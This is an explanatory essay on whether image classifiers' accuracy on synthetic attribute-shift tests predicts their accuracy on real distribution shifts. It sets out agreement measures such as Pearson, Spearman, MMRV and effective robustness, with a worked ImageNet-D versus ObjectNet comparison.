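# Does accuracy on synthetic attribute-shift test sets predict accuracy under real-world distribution shift?

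## What are synthetic attribute-shift tests, and what are they meant to predict?

A synthetic attribute-shift test measures an image model's accuracy on pictures in which a computer has changed one property, such as the background or the weather. Researchers use these tests because photographs of the conditions a model will face are often scarce, and they hope that scores on artificial pictures will predict performance on real ones. Whether they do depends on how the artificial pictures were made and exactly what the scores are meant to predict.

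An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose one has learned to recognize backpacks from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories that has been the field's standard training and test set since the early 2010s. Most of the backpacks in its training images hung on shoulders or lay on floors, and the classifier may have come to rely on those surroundings. It could then fail on a picture that a person would recognize at once, such as a backpack in a wheat field. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave an image generator almost exactly this description, along with hundreds of other settings, and kept the pictures that several models got wrong. One shows a bench in a swimming pool, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, labelled the bench as swimming trunks.

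The wheat field is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write the training data as a mixture of domains, $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of images and labels in domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is that domain's share. The test data have the same form but different shares, $q_d^{\text{test}}$. If the domains are places where a backpack might appear, the wheat field's share is near zero in training and one in the test. In an attribute shift, the domains differ in one nameable property (background, material, style, weather) and the correct label stays the same. Any other accidental change that affects accuracy is a confounding shift.

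A synthetic shift is made by computer, while a natural shift is one that researchers find between sets of unmodified photographs or between training data and the data a model receives in use.

### Four ways to make the pictures

The simplest method alters the pixels of an existing photograph. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The fog, for example, is a random cloud pattern that a short algorithm lays over the picture. Style transfer goes further by using a neural network to repaint one image with the surface look of another. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) used it to replace the texture of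 every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary ImageNet images and 16.4% of the repainted ones. Both methods keep the label and layout of the original photograph, so accuracy on the two versions can be compared closely, but neither method can place an object in a new setting, such as a backpack in a field.

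Cutting and pasting objects between images can itself lower a model's accuracy. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated the objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds and recombined them, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. One version put each object on a random background from its own class, as a control for the effects of editing, and another used a background from a random class. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on the same-class version and 76.3% on the random-class version. About 14 points were therefore lost even when the background's class wasn't misleading, and only the other 6 measure reliance on that class. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed the whole 20-point drop to the background.

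A third method builds the scene in three dimensions and renders it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose a digital model of an object and then set background, texture, pose and zoom, separately or together. The combinations matter, since the paper's classifier recognised a rendered orange well at double zoom except against one sunlit mountain landscape. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) used a commercial game engine to render 88,328 images in 151 ImageNet classes, varying one factor at a time. Rendering gives the most exact control of the four methods, but it requires a digital model of every object, and the models themselves can make an object harder or easier to recognise. In the *3DB* experiments, a ResNet-18 recognised a rendered mug, in an easy pose on plain white, 13.4% of the time, against 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For bananas,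 accuracy was higher on the renders, at 96.8% against 82.0%.

The newest method, also used for the wheat field, is text-to-image generation. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. The result is a generated shift. A careful test pairs it with base images, which the same generator makes without the attribute change, from a prompt like "a photo of a backpack". Some methods work more like editing. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons to the generator that act as sliders, making snow or a cartoon style stronger while keeping the composition roughly the same. They covered 14 such shifts at five strengths.

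Text-to-image generators can now produce almost any setting that a sentence can describe, but the prompt leaves the rest of the image unspecified. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for plates with utensils and got plates that were nearly always empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually hold food. A drop in accuracy on those images might therefore have little to do with the utensils. To address this, they learned a new "word" for each class from the dataset's own training images and used it in the prompt in place of the ordinary noun. The generator can also fail to draw the object at all, so these tests need a human or automatic filter, which the other methods mostly don't require.

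### The natural shifts used for comparison

A synthetic score predicts something only if there is a real result to set beside it. Eight benchmarks supply most of those results.

- ImageNetV2 holds new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered from ImageNet's original source by its original procedure, so that only small details of selection differ.
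- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs of household objects that people posed in their own homes at random rotations, against random backgrounds and from random viewpoints, under instructions from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*.
- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, a kind of picture that ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave out.
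- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) by Wang, Ge and colleagues, matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale but consists of sketch-like images.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, has 7,500 unmodified photographs that differ from the training data in being hard, since the collectors kept only those that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong.
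- OOD-CV has real photographs of ten kinds of object that depart from its training set in one of five labelled factors, weather among them.
- ACDC shows real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night, where driving models have usually learned from clear daylight.
- WILDS combines ten datasets from practical applications, in which the test data come from, for instance, a new hospital, a new wildlife camera, another region or a later year.

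Few of these are attribute shifts in the strict sense. ImageNetV2 changes no identifiable attribute, and ObjectNet changes three at once, though it records each of them. ImageNet-A is difficult because of how its makers chose the pictures. Only the weather photographs in OOD-CV and ACDC come close to changing a single attribute. "Natural" here means that nobody altered the image to make the test, which is a loose use of the word for a sketch or an embroidered dog.

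### Four claims in the word "predict"

Researchers disagree about how informative synthetic tests are. Koh and colleagues warned that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to shifts in real deployments. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that training methods designed around artificial distortions also raised accuracy on ImageNet-R and on real blurry photographs, and took this as support for synthetic benchmarks. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about the word "predict", which can stand for any of four claims.

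The most demanding prediction is that accuracy will be the same on generated and real images, so a model that gets 80% of the generated wheat fields right will also get 80% of the photographed ones right. This can fail even if the generator works well. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training images and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Accuracy held at about 95% under mild weather and fell under stronger weather, but it stayed above the model's accuracy on OOD-CV's real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differ in image quality, size and noise. If so, the photographs isolated the effect of weather less well than the generated images did.

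One can ask instead for the same accuracy drop, meaning accuracy on the unshifted test minus accuracy on the shifted one. Each side then needs its own baseline:

$$\text{synthetic drop} = A(\text{base images}) - A(\text{shifted images})$$

$$\text{real drop} = A(\text{ordinary photographs}) - A(\text{shifted photographs})$$

Subtracting accuracy on generated images with the attribute from accuracy on those without it removes anything that makes generated images easier or harder in general, provided that this effect is equally large in both sets. The resulting drop and the accuracy itself can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled corruption error so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 100. ResNet-50 clearly improved on this, with a score of 76.7. But corruption added about as much to ResNet-50's ordinary error as to AlexNet's, so the newer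 network did better on corrupted images mainly because it did better on all images.

The third claim, ranking agreement, is only that both tests put the models in the same order. Researchers usually express it as a correlation. Ranking agreement is enough for choosing between models, but the invented percentages below show how little it can imply about the other claims.

| Model | Ordinary photographs | Photographed wheat fields | Real drop | Base images | Generated wheat fields | Synthetic drop |
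|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 20 | 92 | 85 | 7 |
| B | 76 | 52 | 24 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| C | 70 | 41 | 29 | 86 | 78 | 8 |

Model A beats B, and B beats C, on both generated and real images of wheat fields, so a buyer who uses the generated images to pick the best model picks correctly. An engineer who needs 75% accuracy in the field would wrongly approve all three, because they reach it on the generated images but not on real ones. The drops in accuracy are also misleading, since B's is the largest on generated images but C's is the largest on real ones.

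Much the same happened between two sets of real photographs. When Recht and colleagues ran existing models on ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. The relation was close to linear, with new accuracy about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model that scored 80% on the original test would therefore score about 69% on the new one. Such a line can predict a model's accuracy on the new test, not just its rank, but fitting it requires real results for many models, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

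Even the ranking of models may depend on how severe the synthetic shift is. In the *CNS-Bench* experiments, a standard vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) beat its rivals under a mild painting style but fell behind them under a strong one. A synthetic ranking therefore applies to a particular severity, and real photographs are seldom labeled with one.

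The last claim is that a model's failures on synthetic images recur on real ones. Suppose that 100 scenes exist as both generated images and photographs, and that a model gets 70 right in each set. The 30 failures in each set could be the same scenes or not overlap at all, so equal accuracy doesn't show that failures recur. A developer may need only a coarser match, such as poor accuracy on wheat fields in both sets, to decide which photographs to collect next. Leclerc and colleagues made this kind of match a design goal of their renderer. They wanted the weaknesses it exposed to hold in the physical world and not depend on artifacts of simulation.

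If every model has the same accuracy on the synthetic and real-world tests, the models must rank in the same order on both. A matching order doesn't guarantee matching accuracy, because scores can differ between the tests without changing which models score higher.

### Why anyone wants a proxy

The direct way to learn how a classifier handles backpacks in unusual places is to put backpacks there and photograph them. ObjectNet is the largest of the benchmarks above that were made this way. Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were of screens, taken by workers who did not own the object. Workers spent about a minute and a half on each object and earned an average of ten dollars an hour. If every photograph took that long, wages came to roughly $24,000, or a little under 50 cents for each picture kept, before the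 cost of building the software and checking the results.

That sum is not prohibitive, but what people can stage is a tighter constraint. The ObjectNet workers could choose only a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom, so they could not photograph an object in a wheat field. The organisers dropped more than a hundred objects from a list of 420 household objects, including beds, which are hard to move, and fire alarms, which are unsafe to handle. Vendrow and colleagues note that staged photography may be infeasible for some objects, such as polar bears. Searching the web costs less, but they found that results for unusual combinations of object and setting often lacked one or the other.

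Generating test images takes less human labour and makes it easier to cover a wide range of settings. Bordes and colleagues rendered about 200,000 images in roughly an hour on 64 graphics processors. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang and colleagues paired 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, which makes nearly 62,000 combinations, and adding another setting takes one more line of text. They still used 679 workers to check that the images they kept showed the objects in their labels.

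## How is agreement between a synthetic test and a real one measured?

Each of the four claims about prediction needs its own measure. Most comparisons use a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. Robotics researchers, who compare robots' success in simulation with their success in the physical world, have added a measure of how serious the ranking errors are.

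In the formulas below, $x_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$ on the synthetic test, $y_i$ is its accuracy on the real one, and $n$ is the number of models.

### Four measures

Pearson correlation measures how close the models lie to a straight line on a plot of real against synthetic accuracy:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

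Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average accuracies. The coefficient is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or height. For the invented models A, B and C in the wheat-field table, $r$ is 0.94, although all three score 25 to 37 points lower on the photographs than on the generated images. A high Pearson correlation therefore shows that a line like the one for ImageNetV2 would convert synthetic scores into real ones fairly well, but not that the two scores are equal.

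Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. If no two models tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tests. Models A, B and C come in the same order on both, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1. Spearman's coefficient tests ranking agreement and nothing else.

For the claim of equal accuracy, the natural measure is the mean absolute error:

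$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The error is 30 points for the three invented models, which is the figure the engineer in that example needed. Using accuracy drops instead of accuracies tests the second claim, and the error falls to 16 points. The two drops need separate baselines here, because a shared baseline would cancel out and leave the error in the accuracies again.

The fourth measure comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. A policy here is the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements. Li and colleagues wanted a simulator that would tell developers which of two policies is better, and they thought both correlation coefficients had drawbacks for that purpose. Pearson's coefficient penalises a curved relation even if the order is perfect, and it can swing on small differences when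 the policies perform similarly in reality. Spearman's ignores margins, so confusing two policies that are one point apart costs as much as confusing two that are forty points apart. Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; |y_i-y_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the two tests put models $i$ and $j$ in opposite orders and 0 otherwise. MMRV takes the largest gap in real performance between each model and any model it is misordered with, then averages those gaps over all the models. Zero is a perfect score. MMRV still tests ranking agreement, but it weights each mistake by how much real performance someone would lose by picking the wrong one of the two models. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes for robots, reports it beside Pearson's coefficient for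 this reason.

The weighting can matter a good deal. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies in three simulators and on a real robot. Li and colleagues' simulator, SIMPLER, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the real-robot results when the researchers changed the scene's appearance. Another simulator, REALM, had the same correlation when they introduced unfamiliar objects. But MMRV was 0.102 for SIMPLER and 0.023 for REALM, so SIMPLER's ranking errors involved much larger real differences in success.

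None of the four measures can test whether failures on the synthetic test recur on the real one, because they all start from average accuracy. The robot study came closer by measuring which kinds of change hurt a policy most. It rescaled each policy's success rates so that the least damaging kind of change scored 0 and the most damaging scored 1. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects averaged 1.00 across the policies and altered layouts averaged 0.68. In the simulator VLA-Arena, the order was reversed, with 0.30 for objects and 1.00 for layouts. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness, even though its average Spearman correlation with reality was a respectable 0.58. Even a perfect match on this measure would not show whether the same individual scenes cause failure.

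### A worked example: ImageNet-D and ObjectNet

Zhang and colleagues published the accuracies of 14 models on ImageNet-D, their generated test, and ObjectNet, the photographs that people staged at home. These accuracies are enough to calculate all four measures, with ObjectNet as the real test. The first seven rows are CLIP models and multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words. The last seven are ordinary classifiers.

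| Model | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | ObjectNet rank | ImageNet-D rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.66 | 71.95 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.57 | 71.96 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 77.54 | 64.76 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| LLaVA | 76.02 | 49.65 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 54.87 | 21.90 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 43.67 | 21.61 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| CLIP RN101 | 42.89 | 21.96 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
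| ViT-B/16 | 34.79 | 12.00 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| WideResNet101 | 34.37 | 10.98 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.70 | 9.27 | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| ResNet101 | 32.34 | 12.64 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| DenseNet161 | 31.86 | 11.85 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 27.59 | 8.07 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| VGG19 | 27.19 | 10.28 | 14 | 12 | 4 |

The last column adds up to 40, which gives

$$\rho_{14} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{14 \times 195} = 0.91$$

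The seven classifiers fill the bottom seven places on both tests, so their rank differences stay the same if one ranks them on their own. Their part of the last column adds up to 32:

$$\rho_{7} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 32}{7 \times 48} = 0.43$$

With only seven models, Spearman's coefficient must reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A reader could therefore call the agreement excellent or undetectable, depending on which models are included. Pearson's coefficient also falls sharply, while the mean absolute error and MMRV change little.

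| Measure | Claim it bears on | All 14 models | Seven classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | A line converts one score into the other | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Spearman | Same ranking | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error | Same accuracy | 19.5 points | 20.8 points |
| MMRV | Same ranking, weighted by real gaps | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

The two coefficients fall so far because the 14 models form three separate groups. Every multimodal model beats every CLIP model on both tests, and every CLIP model beats every classifier. These differences between groups account for most of the 0.91. Shuffling the ImageNet-D ranks at random within each group would still give an average $\rho$ of 0.85, and reversing the order within all three groups would give 0.69. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) shows the same effect with simulated data. It takes 20 points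 with no correlation, splits them into two groups of ten, and moves the groups apart. Pearson's coefficient rises with the distance, although nothing changes within either group.

The order of the groups is still a real result, and it could help a buyer choose between a CLIP model and a VGG network. But part of the multimodal models' lead comes from how Zhang and colleagues tested them. Classifiers had to pick the right label from the full list of categories, while the multimodal models chose between the right label and the wrong category that a CLIP model ranked highest. Guessing between two options would score 50%. The original LLaVA scored 49.65%, yet it is fourth in the ImageNet-D ranking, more than 27 points above the best CLIP model in the table. Leaving out the four multimodal models lowers $\rho$ to 0.77.

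The coefficient is low for the seven classifiers, but it rises to 0.70, clearly above zero, when the ten others in the paper's appendix are included, for a total of 17. The larger set includes weak older networks such as VGG11 and ResNet18, so its ObjectNet scores range from 22% to 35%, compared with 27% to 35% for the seven. Models with similar scores are harder to rank. Zhang and colleagues selected ImageNet-D's pictures by keeping those that fooled certain models, which may also have changed the ranking.

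Close scores also explain why MMRV looks so good for the seven classifiers. Their ObjectNet scores differ by at most 7.6 points, so even a complete reversal of their ranking would give an MMRV of only 6.4 points. The actual value of 3.0 is nearly half of that. The largest ranking error in the table by this measure is between two CLIP models. ViT-B/16 leads RN101 by 12 points on ObjectNet but trails it by 0.06 points on ImageNet-D, or about three pictures out of 4,835.

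Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found the same dependence on the choice of models across more than 40 language-model benchmarks. Two benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on models drawn at random, and the difference was larger for smaller sets of models. They recommend reporting agreement at several levels, such as over 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They also warn against applying one threshold to every coefficient. In their data, Pearson's coefficient was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's. Kendall's is another rank measure, equal to the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the seven classifiers, Kendall's coefficient is 0.33 and Pearson's is 0.59.

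### How many models are enough?

A correlation over a handful of models is an estimate, and another handful would have given a different one. A confidence interval shows how far the estimate could plausibly be from the value for all models of the same kind. For Pearson's coefficient, the usual 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \;\pm\; \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The transformation is needed because $r$ cannot exceed 1, so the true value can lie further below a high estimate than above it. The width depends on $n$, the number of models, and the number of test images doesn't appear in the formula. For Spearman's coefficient, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, recommend multiplying the 1.96 by $\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}$, which widens the interval somewhat.

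| Number of models | Observed $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.92 |

With only six models, a correlation of 0.85 is compatible with almost no relation. Li and colleagues, for example, tested six policies on moving one object near another and found a Pearson correlation of 0.855 between simulation and reality. Their other two tasks gave 0.976 and 0.942. The three results together are stronger evidence than any one of them, though all three come from the same six policies. The confidence interval formula is also unreliable for samples this small. Bonett and Wright cite advice from 1938 to use it for Pearson correlations only with 25 or more points. The formula also assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve, which scores in three separate clusters do not.

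Estimating agreement precisely takes more models than most studies have. Bonett and Wright calculated that a confidence interval 0.2 wide requires 56 models for a Pearson correlation of 0.8 and 72 for a Spearman correlation of 0.8. Perlitz and colleagues drew many subsets of models from real leaderboards and found that the standard deviation of the agreement scores approached 0.25 for the smallest subsets. They recommend using at least ten models. With ten, an observed $r$ of 0.85 would still have a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.96.

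For the seven classifiers, Bonett and Wright's formula gives an interval for $\rho$ of −0.51 to 0.90. This range includes strong positive, zero and moderately negative correlations, so the estimate of 0.43 is not evidence that ImageNet-D fails to rank classifiers. For the 17 classifiers, the interval is 0.27 to 0.90.

Some papers report a significance test instead of an interval, or alongside one. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compared the ranking of 12 models on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes and found a Spearman correlation of 0.92. The researchers shuffled the real scores 10,000 times and counted how often the correlation was at least that high, which gave a p-value of 0.0002. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test doesn't establish that the true correlation is near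 0.92. Leaving out two of the real cases, both changes at US banks, lowered the measured correlation to 0.73.

The bank cases point to a second source of error, the sampling of test items. Even two tests of exactly the same ability will sometimes disagree about which of two models is better, because each contains a limited number of items. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, derives how much disagreement to expect. For one pair of models and two independent tests of $N$ items each, the expected Kendall agreement is

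$$\operatorname{erf}^2\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the models, $\sigma$ is the spread of one model's score from item to item, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. As the tests grow, disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

On ImageNet-D, which has 4,835 pictures, ResNet101 leads ViT-B/16 by 0.64 points. If this is the true gap and the two models' errors are independent, the formula gives 0.44, meaning that two tests of this size would rank the pair the same way only 72% of the time, even if both contained the same kind of picture. Some of the disagreement in how the seven classifiers rank is therefore probably noise, and we could not realistically expect a perfect $\rho$.

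### Models that share a design or training data

All of these intervals are calculated as if every model were an independent observation. Suppose an evaluator tests seven models, finds a correlation of 0.85, and then enters each model twice. The correlation stays at 0.85, but the interval narrows from 0.27–0.98 to 0.58–0.95 because the formula now uses 14 points, even though the duplicates add no information. Two networks with the same architecture and training images aren't exact copies, but they tend to make similar mistakes, so the second adds less evidence than an independent model would.

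Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the error of counting repeated measurements as independent observations. If researchers measure ten participants before and after training, they have ten independent observations. Treating the results as 20 lowers the correlation that counts as significant from 0.63 to 0.44. Robot studies can run into the same problem. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations between simulation and reality over 16 pairs of a method and a task. Because methods and tasks repeat across the pairs, the 16 points carry less information than 16 unrelated ones would. When tasks are pooled, the correlation can also be high merely because some tasks are hard in both simulation and reality.

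Many of the 14 models in the ImageNet-D table are related. Three are versions of LLaVA, and two of those use the same language model as MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 13B. The three CLIP models come from a single project, and the seven classifiers all come from work on ImageNet. The 17 classifiers in the appendix include four VGG networks, four ResNets and four DenseNets, and the models within each family differ mainly in size.

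Linguists also work with data points that aren't independent, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles this by splitting each language's position into a part it shares with its family and a part of its own, and estimating a separate correlation for each. In one analysis of two grammatical features, the correlation between families was clearly positive. Within families the estimate was 0.50, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, which is too wide to tell whether the features are correlated there.

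The 17 classifiers can be split in roughly the same way. Within a family, the two tests rank 19 of 22 pairs in the same order, mostly because larger versions of a design beat smaller ones on both. Averaging each family into a single point leaves five points, and the Spearman correlation across them is 0.10. If the wide ResNets count as ResNets, there are four points and the correlation is 0.40. These results give little evidence that ImageNet-D ranks designs correctly, though so few points can't show that it doesn't. Much of the 0.70 correlation may reflect only that bigger networks do better on both tests. A correlation between two sets of raw accuracies can't separate that general advantage from effective robustness, which is accuracy under a shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

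## Is the agreement more than general accuracy?

Larger networks, more training data and longer training raise accuracy on nearly every image test. A synthetic test is therefore worth running as a proxy only if its results improve on predictions of real-shift accuracy made from accuracy on unshifted images alone.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured how well ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under distribution shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested each on held-out images from its training dataset and on a shifted set. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. This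 stretches the top of the range, where each further percentage point is harder to gain.

On many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy explained by the line. CIFAR-10 is a set of very small photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs gathered in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
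| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the training images, only moved it along the line.

These fits have an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to validate a synthetic test. Fog is a synthetic shift and CIFAR-10.2 is a natural one. Suppose the same models take both tests, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of the two shifted scores with ordinary accuracy. If $q$ is the correlation between the models' deviations from the two lines, the two shifted scores correlate at

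$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2 + q\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With $r_1^2 = 0.990$ and $r_2^2 = 0.997$, the correlation between the two tests is 0.993 if the deviations are unrelated. It is 0.999 if they match perfectly and 0.988 if they are exactly opposed, so that every model that does unusually well on fog for its general accuracy does unusually badly on CIFAR-10.2. A correlation of 0.99 between the tests is therefore almost no evidence about whether robustness to fog carries over.

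### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to remove the effect of ordinary accuracy when comparing models' robustness. They start with two hypothetical models, one that falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate under the shift, but it started 10 points higher. They call the first more robust because it lost 5 points and the second lost 14.

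To make this exact, they ask how accurate an ordinary model with the same starting accuracy would be under the shift. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests, and let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model that scores $x$ on the ordinary test. Then

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

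They estimated $\beta$ from 78 ImageNet models trained without any special technique for robustness. The fit is a straight line on a logit scale, which is much like the probit scale but uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = w\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}\left(\frac{1-x}{x}\right)^{w}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. At 80% accuracy, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, which gives an expected accuracy of 66.7%. At 90%, they fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which gives 81.8%. The first model's effective robustness is then 8.3 points and the second's is −5.8. A harsher shift would change both figures, but the first model's effective robustness is higher for any line that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

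Unlike effective robustness, the accuracy drop doesn't control for general accuracy. On the line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNetV2, a model with 60% accuracy on the original test set would drop by 13.6 points, and a model with 80% would drop by 11.4. Both have an effective robustness of zero, so the 2.2-point difference comes from their general accuracy. Drops on two tests can therefore correlate through general accuracy, just as raw accuracies can.

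A model can also get above the line by becoming worse at the ordinary test. For this reason Taori and colleagues added relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when one applies a technique to a model $f$ and gets a new model $f'$:

$$\text{relative robustness}(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Adversarial training, which exposes a model to images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it, shows the difference between effective and relative robustness. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their average relative robustness, calculated for the ResNet-50s, was −8.5 points. On average, they lost less accuracy under the shift than expected, but were still less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training.

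To validate a synthetic test, one should therefore correlate effective robustness on it with effective robustness on the real shift. Taori and colleagues did this for image corruptions and ImageNetV2 and found a correlation of only 0.24. However, there was little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the three they named as the main positive outliers were just 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line. The largest value on ImageNet-R was 29.1 points, so there is much more for a proxy to predict.

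Effective robustness also depends on which models define the line. For photographs from wildlife cameras, Miller and colleagues found one line for networks pretrained on ImageNet and another for networks trained from scratch. A typical pretrained network can therefore look robust when measured against the line for networks trained from scratch. No single line fits ImageNet-A, because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance, while among stronger models each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

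### A toy model of why one shift predicts another

How high should the correlation be, once general accuracy is out of the way? Suppose an evaluator generates objects on unusual backgrounds and compares the resulting accuracy drops with those on real photographs that have both unusual backgrounds and unusual viewpoints. Write each model's drops as

$$S = B + G, \qquad N = B + V$$

where $S$ is the synthetic drop and $N$ the natural one. $B$ is the loss from relying on background, $V$ the loss from relying on viewpoint, and $G$ the reaction to generator artifacts that is left after subtracting accuracy on base images. Assume that the three terms vary independently across models, each with variance $v$. Only $B$ appears in both drops, so their covariance is $v$, and each drop has variance $2v$:

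$$\text{corr}(S,N) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{2v}\,\sqrt{2v}} = 0.5$$

If a better generator removes the artifacts, $G$ disappears and the variance of the synthetic drop falls to $v$:

$$\text{corr}(B,N) = \frac{v}{\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{2v}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71$$

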